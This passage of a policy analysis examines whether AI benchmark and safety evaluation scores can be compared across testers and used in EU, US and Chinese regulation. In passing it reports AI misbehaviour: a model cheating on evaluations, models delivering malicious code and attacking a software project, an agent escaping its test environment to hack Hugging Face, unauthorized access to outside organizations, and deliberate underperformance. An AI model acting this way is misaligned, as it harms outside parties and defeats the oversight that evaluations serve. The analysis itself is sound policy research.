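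There is good evidence that rankings can survive contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared how 47 public models ranked on the original questions of four benchmarks and on reworded versions, which a model is less likely to have memorized. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Contamination had apparently raised most models' scores to a similar degree, so their order changed little.

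This reassurance has limits. The 47 models are from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. As a check, the researchers also deliberately trained a model on test questions, and it fell 17 places when they reworded the questions. In their simulation, the ranking began to change noticeably once some models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points. The very uneven leak rates on HumanEval suggest that newer models may have advantages that differ by that much, although a leaked question does not always lead to an extra correct answer.

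As models improve, fewer benchmark questions distinguish between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in an ageing benchmark comes from the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked. If only 20 such questions remain and a model gets half of them right, the standard error of its score on them is 11 percentage points, too large to rank models with similar scores.

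How evaluators score cheating can change a model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's usual rule, which does not count cheating as success. If its cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6's published result.

Safety rankings are even less reliable. In its own alignment tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and better behaved than other developers' models. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Opus 4.8, and more often than all three OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, because Anthropic's tests cover many kinds of behaviour and AISI's cover only one. But an authority that used one set of tests to predict how the models would rank on the other would have got the order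 wrong.

The case for using scores as an early warning is better, because a warning doesn't need an exact score. Models outperformed experts on biology benchmarks while giving novices little measurable help in a laboratory. Those results may be an early warning, if knowledge comes before practical ability, or they may be a false alarm. An authority can't tell which from the benchmark alone, or how much time remains. It could respond by funding an uplift study, whose expense would be small compared with the harm of banning a harmless model or missing a dangerous one.

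A warning also has to come before the harm. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 mentions that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, but AISI wrote the scenarios that measured this danger only after the model had attacked a real software project.

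## Attempts to standardize testing and reporting

Premise 5 of the argument is that someone sets the procedure and checks that testers followed it. The Basel Committee sets the procedure for banks, but no organization does so for AI evaluations. Testers instead have voluntary guidance, much of it still in draft, and the most developed guidance covers the simplest kind of test.

Organizations that want more consistency can standardize the test itself, the way testers work, or what testers report. Suppose one institute reports that a model scored 70% on a test of chemistry knowledge, and another reports 75% for a different model. If a single organization gave both models the same hidden questions, the gap could no longer come from a difference between testers. Shared working methods would make mistakes less likely but leave many differences between the two setups. Shared reporting rules would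 change neither score, but readers might learn that one institute had allowed one attempt per question and the other had allowed four.

### NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations

The main attempt to standardize how testers work is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026, mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI. It divides an evaluation into three stages:

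| Stage | Main practices |
|---|---|
| Define objectives and select benchmarks | Write down what the evaluation should measure and why; check whether each benchmark measures it |
| Implement and run the evaluation | Design the protocol, keep track of results, look for bugs |
| Analyse and report the results | State the uncertainty, share details and data, limit claims to what the evidence supports |

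According to the draft described in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), automated benchmarks are most useful for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and less useful for tasks that are subjective, change over time, or involve people working with the model. The draft also describes whether to allow internet access during a test as an especially consequential choice, because a model may look up the answers.

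NIST accepted comments on the draft until March 31 and did not plan to publish them, but some commenters released their own. Citing more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, researchers at Princeton University asked for the draft to cover reliability as well as accuracy. Besides repeated runs, they asked for tests with reworded instructions and simulated technical faults, and for reports on how serious each failure is. An accuracy score counts an agent that returns an answer in the wrong format the same as one that deletes a company's database, because both fail the task.

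A coalition of 18 civil society groups objected to omissions in the draft and wants NIST to require tests for discrimination in AI used in housing, lending, employment and similar fields. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the National Fair Housing Alliance applied the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when the tester decides what to measure. A tester who never checks whether a model steers Black and white buyers to different neighbourhoods can miss this discrimination even after following every later step correctly.

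The Network's July 2026 guidance still links to the January draft, so a final version had apparently not appeared by then. Any final version would also be voluntary.

NIST is also developing guidance, NIST AI 200-2. The draft, announced on August 7, introduces the "TEVV-Athlon", named after the abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that helps organizations build their own tests instead of all using the same ones. A hospital that wants to know whether a system suits its own patients may well prefer a custom test, but a regulator can't compare scores from two hospitals that each built their own.

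### The Network's best practice document

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it refers them to NIST AI 800-2 for many details. UK AISI expects that agreement between the institutes will make evaluations more comparable.

The document's rule on comparability separates scoring from generation. Testers should always keep the scoring criteria, marking scheme and grader the same for every model. They may vary the prompt and generation settings if they want to find out what each model can do at its best.

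The rule would have removed only some of the disagreement in the Network's 2024 pilot exercise. On the mathematics test, it would have required the teams to extract final answers in the same way, which is part of scoring, but they could still have allowed different numbers of tokens for reasoning, which is part of generation. The rule would also have allowed the different prompts that caused the gap in reading comprehension.

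The document also doesn't name a marking scheme or grader that every institute should use. Two institutes with different graders can therefore each follow the rule in their own comparisons and still get scores that aren't comparable with each other.

Keeping the same grader over time can be difficult. In its housing tests, NFHA found that the company behind a grading model might withdraw it, which would break the evaluation. The Network's advice to keep complete logs partly solves this, because a tester who has saved every answer can have a new grader mark them again without rerunning the old models. Differences in how the answers were generated are harder to correct later, because the logs can't show what an old model would have written in response to a new prompt.

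Another piece of advice could make scores look more reproducible than they are. The Network tells testers to check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large differences, in order to detect a host that runs a model badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a tester who investigates only surprising scores will tend to end up close to the developer's figure. The check is also weak because the document recommends doing it on the exploratory questions, and suggests using only two to five of those. With five questions, each answer changes the score by 20 percentage points.

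The biggest limit is the document's scope. It excludes:

- tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them;
- tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests;
- propensity evaluations;
- human uplift studies and open-world evaluations;
- assessments that need experts in a field;
- the design of new evaluations;
- the interpretation of results.

The document excludes evaluations of agents, uplift studies, open-world evaluations, and safeguard and propensity tests. It points to guidance by others for the first three, but names none for safeguard or propensity tests. The excluded evaluations cover much of what an authority would want to know about a dangerous model. For example, a refusal rate comes from a safeguard test, and the scenarios in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders tested an agent's propensities.

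The document also excludes interpretation. A tester can follow all of it and report that a model scored 60%, with a proper error bar, but an authority won't find guidance in it on whether 60% is worrying or whether it can be compared with a 55% from another country. UK AISI says the members will next work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

### Shared tests with hidden questions

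When one organization runs the same test on every model, differences between testers can't affect the scores. NIST launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organizations can submit a dataset that nobody else has access to and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same metrics. Since the developers never see the data, they can't train their models on it. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that gives each score with its uncertainty.

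NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none of them measures a model's ability to help with an attack. NIST wants to expand to hundreds of tests and eventually handle sensitive government data. It has set no dates for the four phases of growth, which depend on its capacity and on how many organizations take part.

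Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can opt out. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that results on the current tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data or tasks. The leaderboard will therefore support a claim that one model did better than another on a particular genomics task, for example, but not yet a claim about genomics in general.

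DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released on October 28, 2026, measures something closer to what security agencies want to know. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, the American institute, which chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it has 600 questions, such as how to carry out a chemical synthesis, whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Older benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, which models can learn to recognize and refuse.

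Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error at 67% is 1.9 points. Unless two models' answers are compared question by question, a test of this size can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 8 points or more. The best models' 17-point lead over a typical one is therefore probably real, but models with similar scores would be hard to tell apart.

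Higher accuracy on DualChem means a model is more useful to chemists and potentially more useful to poisoners, so the score alone doesn't show which model is safer. Scale also found that models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from experts' ratings, and that models usually answered even when they recognized that the answer could be misused. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

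Scale keeps the test data hidden because models adapt to widely distributed tests. But Scale also builds tests for private companies, so an authority that relies on DualChem has to trust Scale to keep the questions from the developers being tested.

AILuminate is a standardized safety test for AI models from the industry consortium MLCommons. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Developers can use 12,000 practice prompts to find and fix problems, while the official test uses another 12,000 prompts that are hidden from them. Specialized AI models grade the answers.

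AILuminate reports a grade based mainly on how often a model gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference system:

| Grade | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Less than 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's rate |

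If the reference system gives unacceptable answers 4% of the time, a model with a rate of 3.5% is "good". If MLCommons later switched to a safer reference system with a rate of 2%, the same model would be only "fair", although its behaviour had not changed. Two models with the same grade can also differ a lot. With the 4% reference, models at 2.1% and 5.9% would both be "good", although the second gives almost three times as many unacceptable answers.

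A grade like this is easy to use in a contract or rule, as a minimum capital ratio is. But it is still an average over a fixed list of prompts, so it has the same weaknesses as a refusal rate.

### A draft procedure for uplift studies

Human uplift studies are harder to standardize than benchmarks because they involve people. On November 24, 2026, CAISSI published a first draft on the subject, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), in which "SI" stands for super intelligence. Comments are open until February 22, 2027. Like AI 800-2, the draft is a consultation on best practices, so testers don't yet have a settled procedure.

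Two studies can measure the same model correctly and report different effects because they use different comparison groups. Suppose 30% of novices complete a laboratory task with AI, 20% with only the internet and 10% with only textbooks. AI raises the success rate by half compared with the internet, but triples it compared with textbooks. The internet group also becomes harder to define as search engines add AI answers.

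*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a social science framework for judging a trial on four questions: whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the AI caused the difference between the groups, whether the trial measured what it was supposed to, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. The paper adds a fifth principle on transparency, repeatability and verification, so that others can check the work.

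Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. They document remedies that include shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation software with numbered versions. With a shared library, two teams could give their participants the same tasks, but they would still recruit different people, and a group of biology students might gain less from AI than a group of accountants.

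### Standard reports

A reporting standard lets testers choose their methods but requires them to describe what they did. The most ambitious example is the system in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026), which is based on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with people who produce or use evaluations. Its framework covers five parts of an evaluation: design, preparation, testing, later maintenance and data access, and publication.

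The system also records which test and metric each score refers to. A claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" could refer to several tests. The system links this score to the family of MATH benchmarks, the version called MATH-500 in Artificial Analysis' results, the advanced mathematics questions in that version, and the metric, accuracy. A reader can then see when another developer's "MATH" score comes from a different set of questions.

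The system adds four signals to the results:

- Reproducibility shows whether settings such as the temperature, token limit and prompt are missing.
- Completeness shows how much of the expected documentation exists.
- Provenance shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and which risks are associated with the benchmark.
- Comparability shows whether setups differ and whether the scores from different sources disagree.

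Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, using run data from the Every Eval Ever database. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a score, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and the developers none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its expected documentation.

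For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second result to compare it with. Among the groups of results from several organizations, 51.9% contained results that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. This figure comes from the few cases with more than one reporter, which may not be typical, so it does not mean that half of all AI scores would change if someone else ran the test. The system also collects much of its information automatically, so some of the missing fields may exist in documents it did not process.

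Reuel and colleagues don't require testers to fill in every field, because earlier reporting forms failed when they created too much work. The Basel Committee's mandatory disclosure templates give banks less freedom. An optional card helps a careful tester explain a score, but a developer can hide unfavorable information by leaving fields blank, though the signals make those blanks visible.

In 2025, Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed a related format, Audit Cards, which focuses less on a test's settings than on the people and conditions behind it. An Audit Card describes who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who could review the results. The researchers found that most existing reports left out important parts of this information, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest. A card for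 METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would include the fact that OpenAI had to approve the report.

The Canadian AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency with what it calls selective disclosure, according to a summary by UK AISI. Under this approach, evaluators should state clearly what they wanted to find out and how they tested it, so that others can trust and compare the results. They should withhold sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons or methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers, and test questions could also end up in the training data of later models.

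Withholding details of the most serious tests seems a reasonable compromise for the public, but it makes those tests the hardest to check. Authorities could share the details with each other in confidence, much as bank supervisors inspect a bank's model and data without publishing them.

### International and European standards

Formal standards for AI testing exist, but they don't yet provide a common procedure for measuring dangerous capabilities of advanced models. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification developed jointly by the international bodies ISO and IEC, explains how to measure the performance of classifiers, such as spam filters, which sort things into categories. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. A company can be certified under it without any of its models reaching a particular score.

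ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems and builds on older software testing standards. At the end of 2025, other parts of the series were still in development, including 42119-7 on red teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) and 42119-8 on systems that generate text from prompts.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the work took longer. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to go out for public comment, on October 30, 2025. That month, the two bodies also adopted special measures to speed up the remaining work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The request covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not methods for testing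 whether a general-purpose model could help build a weapon.

In the United States, a report published by NIST in January 2026 lists testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need standards. NIST tries to speed up standard-setting with "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with public input and offers to standards bodies as a starting point. One is for a standard on AI testing. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, welcomed the chance to comment on its outline (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). Another is for a standard on documenting datasets and models. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the zero-draft approach as a route to voluntary standards. Both drafts were still outlines in the autumn of 2025.

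### Whether fixed procedures age too quickly

Critics of standardization object that AI changes faster than any standard can. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to write. GPQA Diamond appeared in November 2023, and less than three years later the best models' scores were close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among 14 "legacy" evaluations. A standard begun in late 2023 that prescribed GPQA Diamond would have been nearly useless for comparing leading models by the time it took effect.

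Testers who want informative scores therefore keep changing their tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, on October 27. It added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. The four unchanged benchmarks make up only 35% of the new index by weight, so scores on the old and new versions can't be compared directly. Banking rules change much more slowly. The output floor that the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 won't reach its full level in Britain and the European banking union until 2030.

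Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information. The tasks that remain useful are difficult, and models' recent gains are concentrated in tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. An average over all the tasks would understate this progress, because scores on the many easy ones hardly change.

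A fixed test also gives developers a target. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI evaluation discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A system tuned for one benchmark may do no better in real use. NFHA makes a similar point about evaluation frameworks, saying that developers who optimize for what a framework measures have less reason to work on anything it leaves out, such as discrimination.

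These objections apply most strongly to prescribing a particular set of questions. Many rules about how to run and report a test go out of date much more slowly. Testers will still need to state the model version, the token limit and the standard error for future benchmarks. The Network also recommends numbering each version of an evaluation so that readers can tell whether two scores come from the same version. An authority could fix such rules now and leave the choice of questions to a body that updates them every few months.

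Some advice on running tests goes out of date. A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task may have been generous for the models of 2024, but it is too low to show much of what newer models can do. A standard would have to specify a method for choosing the limit instead of a fixed number.

Test designers usually address the worry about training to the test by keeping questions hidden. AITE, DualChem and the official part of AILuminate all do this, and 60% of the new Intelligence Index relies on private questions or answers. A developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen, but it can still train on similar ones. If a test has both practice and hidden questions of the same kind, comparing the two scores can reveal memorization. A model that gets 95% on the practice questions and 80% on the hidden ones has probably memorized some of the practice questions. If it gets 95% on both, it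 may have the ability being tested or may have learned to handle that style of question.

Frequent changes to a test would make it impossible to follow progress over time unless testers could connect the old and new versions. School examiners, who can't reuse last year's exam, can do this by giving some pupils both versions or including some of the same questions in each. Suppose several AI models take both an old and a new test, and those that score about 80% on the old one score about 50% on the new one. A later model that scores 50% on the new test would probably have scored about 80% on the old one. Artificial Analysis now publishes a Progress Index that tracks models' abilities over time on one continuous scale.

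Such a link works only if both tests measure the same ability, the models have not memorized the old questions, and the models can still be run on the new test. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open model can run it years later, but a closed model may no longer be available once its developer withdraws it. An authority that wants to compare future models with today's would need developers to keep the old ones available for testing.

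## How laws and regulators use evaluation results

Under Premise 5, someone must check the score as well as set the procedure. An authority can act on a score only once someone has set a threshold for it. In banking, the Basel Committee set the 8% minimum, and national supervisors check whether each bank meets it. For advanced AI models in Europe, developers set most thresholds themselves and measure their own models against them. In the United States, an intelligence agency sets the thresholds and measures the models under a secret procedure. China has published a pass mark, but companies write their own test questions.

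### Four legal uses of a score

A law can use a score in at least four ways, as these invented rules illustrate:

| Use | Invented rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger for extra duties | A model that scores 50% or more on a hacking test must undergo outside testing |
| Pass mark | A company may offer a chatbot only if at least 90% of its answers to test questions are safe |
| Comparison between models | A new model can skip outside testing if it scores no higher than an approved older one |
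| Acceptance of foreign results | A European authority relies on a score that an American institute measured |

Errors in a score matter least when the score only triggers further testing. If a harmless model crosses the threshold by mistake, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, so the authority can set the threshold low and accept false alarms. The trigger still fails if testers make too little effort, because a dangerous model then scores below the threshold.

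A pass mark needs more precision, since an error can keep a harmless product off the market or let a harmful one in. It is also fair only if every company faces an equally difficult test. A comparison between two models can still be valid if an error affects both equally, but both models need the same test under the same conditions. Accepting a foreign score is the most demanding use, because the two countries' institutes have to get similar scores for the same model, care about the same danger and trust each other's checks.

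### Europe's rules for evaluations

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the list doesn't include Meta or DeepSeek. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

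The evaluation rules are in Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. They require three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test. Developers can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and measures to keep test questions out of the training data.
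- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can document how the test differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and test conditions.

The Code's "reproducibility" is narrower than premise 2. If an outside team reruns the developer's code with the developer's scaffold and gets the same score, the score is reproducible in the Code's sense. A team with a different scaffold might still get a very different score, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The Code partly covers this under internal validity, where its examples include varying individual parts of an evaluation, such as prompt strength.

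The Code's requirements for elicitation go further than most current practice. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Their testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it tools and scaffolds like those its users will have. But the Code doesn't specify how skilled or well funded the potential misusers are. It is more precise about people who might steal a model, describing a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of potential misusers would make it easier to compare two developers' elicitation efforts.

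Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators should also get a version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. A developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

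### Who sets the European threshold

The Code lets each developer define its own risk tiers instead of setting one score at which a model becomes too dangerous. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The developer then explains why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Two developers' models could therefore both score 55% on the same hacking test, but one developer might have to add safeguards while the other would not because it set its tier at 70%.

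The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators, which had been considered as measures of whether a developer meets its commitments. It stated that they were not expected in the final version and tightened the reporting requirements instead. LexisNexis described the draft as a shift from prescriptive rules towards flexibility for developers. Dropping the indicators is understandable, since a fixed percentage on a named benchmark would soon have gone out of date, but it leaves the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, without a common figure comparable to the 8% capital minimum.

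The AI Office receives a detailed report on each model before release. The report contains all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and a description of how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. The developer must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The public is entitled at most to a summary, so the AI Office can see differences in setup that the public cannot.

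### When a new model counts as "similarly safe"

In one place, the Code makes a developer's duties depend directly on a comparison of scores. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already gone through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The developer then doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators for the new model or publish a summary of its report.

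The new model qualifies only if its scores on all relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

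The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually choose one of its own. This makes the comparison more reliable, because one team can test both models with the same scaffold and budget. But random variation can still distort the result, especially with several benchmarks. Suppose the new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, and both are tested on five benchmarks. The new model has roughly an even chance of scoring higher on each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it doesn't score higher on any of the five is only about 3% (0.5⁵).

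Allowing for error solves that problem but can also let a more capable model qualify. Suppose the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3 points, and the developer ignores increases of up to 5 points. The equally capable model now qualifies about 78% of the time, but a model that is truly 3 points better on all five tests also qualifies about 23% of the time. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, but it also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, without specifying how wide.

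The Code's second comparison is between different developers' models. Under the Code, a developer need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Unequal elicitation matters more in this comparison because a developer that wants the exemption benefits from testing its own model carelessly and the open model thoroughly, and the exemption clause doesn't name a test to use.

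### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers resemble a bank supervisor's, but the evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

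The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties, and that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, roughly the number of people in the evaluation unit.

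On September 11, the Commission's spokesman said that in extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The publicly reported steps so far are requests for information, and none depends on whether a model's score crossed a threshold.

The most serious cases began with incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, describes two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

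The Act may not apply to models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Huxiu, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and the duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. Signatories of the Code promise to assess risks during development as well, but the Code is voluntary. If this narrow reading of the Act is right, the Commission has least power over the stage at which developers run many of their most dangerous tests.

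### A secret threshold in the United States

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced hacking abilities. They also had to work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns this determination to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials.

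A developer that joins the order's voluntary framework can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The score therefore helps determine whether this early-access provision applies. The order states that it doesn't authorize a mandatory licence for releasing models.

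Developers can decline to share a model early, but they can't opt out of the assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense, objects that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and that the voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so participation may not feel entirely voluntary.

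The US AI evaluation framework remains unpublished. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but the government had blacked out nearly all the content, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group is continuing its lawsuit.

This arrangement uses a single tester and secret tasks, which makes scores easier to compare, as in NIST's AITE programme. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA tests all models alike, how large the random error is or whether the threshold corresponds to any real danger.

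The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects above all to the concentration of authority in the NSA director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside is responsible for catching errors. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also criticizes the secret benchmark and the director's final say. Bank supervisors also check banks' figures, but they use published rules, and assessors from other countries examine how each supervisor's country applies those rules.

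The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as a third party, while the government keeps the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Using them would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable. But they are less independent of the government, because they already work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

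The NSA could publish the number of tasks, the token limit and the standard error without revealing the tasks themselves. Readers could then judge how reliably the benchmark separates covered models from others. The NSA has a stronger reason to keep the threshold secret, because a developer that knew it could aim to score just below it.

### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has the fixed numbers that the European Code avoids. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025, applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix describes the test method and adds two requirements on refusals:

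| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The test in the last row catches models that pass the other tests by refusing to answer anything. Its questions must cover topics such as China's political system, history and culture, which a cautious company might otherwise train its model to avoid.

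Chance is a modest problem with samples of this size. A model whose true rate of safe outputs is 89% would pass a test of 1,000 questions about one time in six. The choice of questions matters more, because each company writes its own. The standard specifies how many questions to write, which risks they must cover, and that companies must update the questions at least once a month. A company with easy questions can report 96% while a safer model tested on harder questions scores 91%.

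The companies run these tests themselves, and the standard also serves as a reference for authorities and outside testing organizations. An authority could make the results comparable by using its own hidden questions to test every model. It could also look at each risk separately, which the 90% average doesn't require. For example, only 20 of the 2,000 questions need to concern invasion of privacy, so a model that answered all 20 unsafely and the rest safely would score about 99%.

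### Relying on another country's score

The three systems also measure different things. The American benchmark is about hacking. The Chinese list begins with content that violates "socialist core values", then covers discrimination, commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. It doesn't name help with hacking or biological weapons. The European Code covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A model could therefore pass in China and be a covered frontier model in the United States without either authority making a mistake.

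A European authority therefore can't substitute a passing result from a Chinese evaluation for its own assessment of weapons risk. It might want to use the NSA's result on hacking, but it would need to see the method, which is secret.

The European Code offers a limited way to use foreign results. Its definition of an independent outside evaluator requires independence from the developer but doesn't mention nationality or whether the evaluator is a government body. A foreign AI safety institute could apparently fill this role if it had the necessary skills and agreed to protect confidential information. The developer would then include the institute's report in its own, and the AI Office could examine the method along with the score. The AI Office would not accept the result automatically, but a second institute would not have to repeat the whole test.

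### Guard bands

A score close to a legal threshold doesn't show which side of it the model is on, even when everyone agrees on the test. Engineers handle this problem with a guard band, a safety margin around the threshold that allows for measurement error. Police often do something similar by subtracting a few km/h from a speed camera's reading before fining a driver.

Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model that scores 50% or more on a hacking test. A developer reports 46%, with a standard error of 3 points, which is what the usual formula gives for about 276 tasks. If the model's true score were 50%, the test would still produce 46% or less about 9% of the time. An authority that wants to miss such a model no more than 5% of the time needs a guard band of

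1.645 × 3 = 4.9 points.

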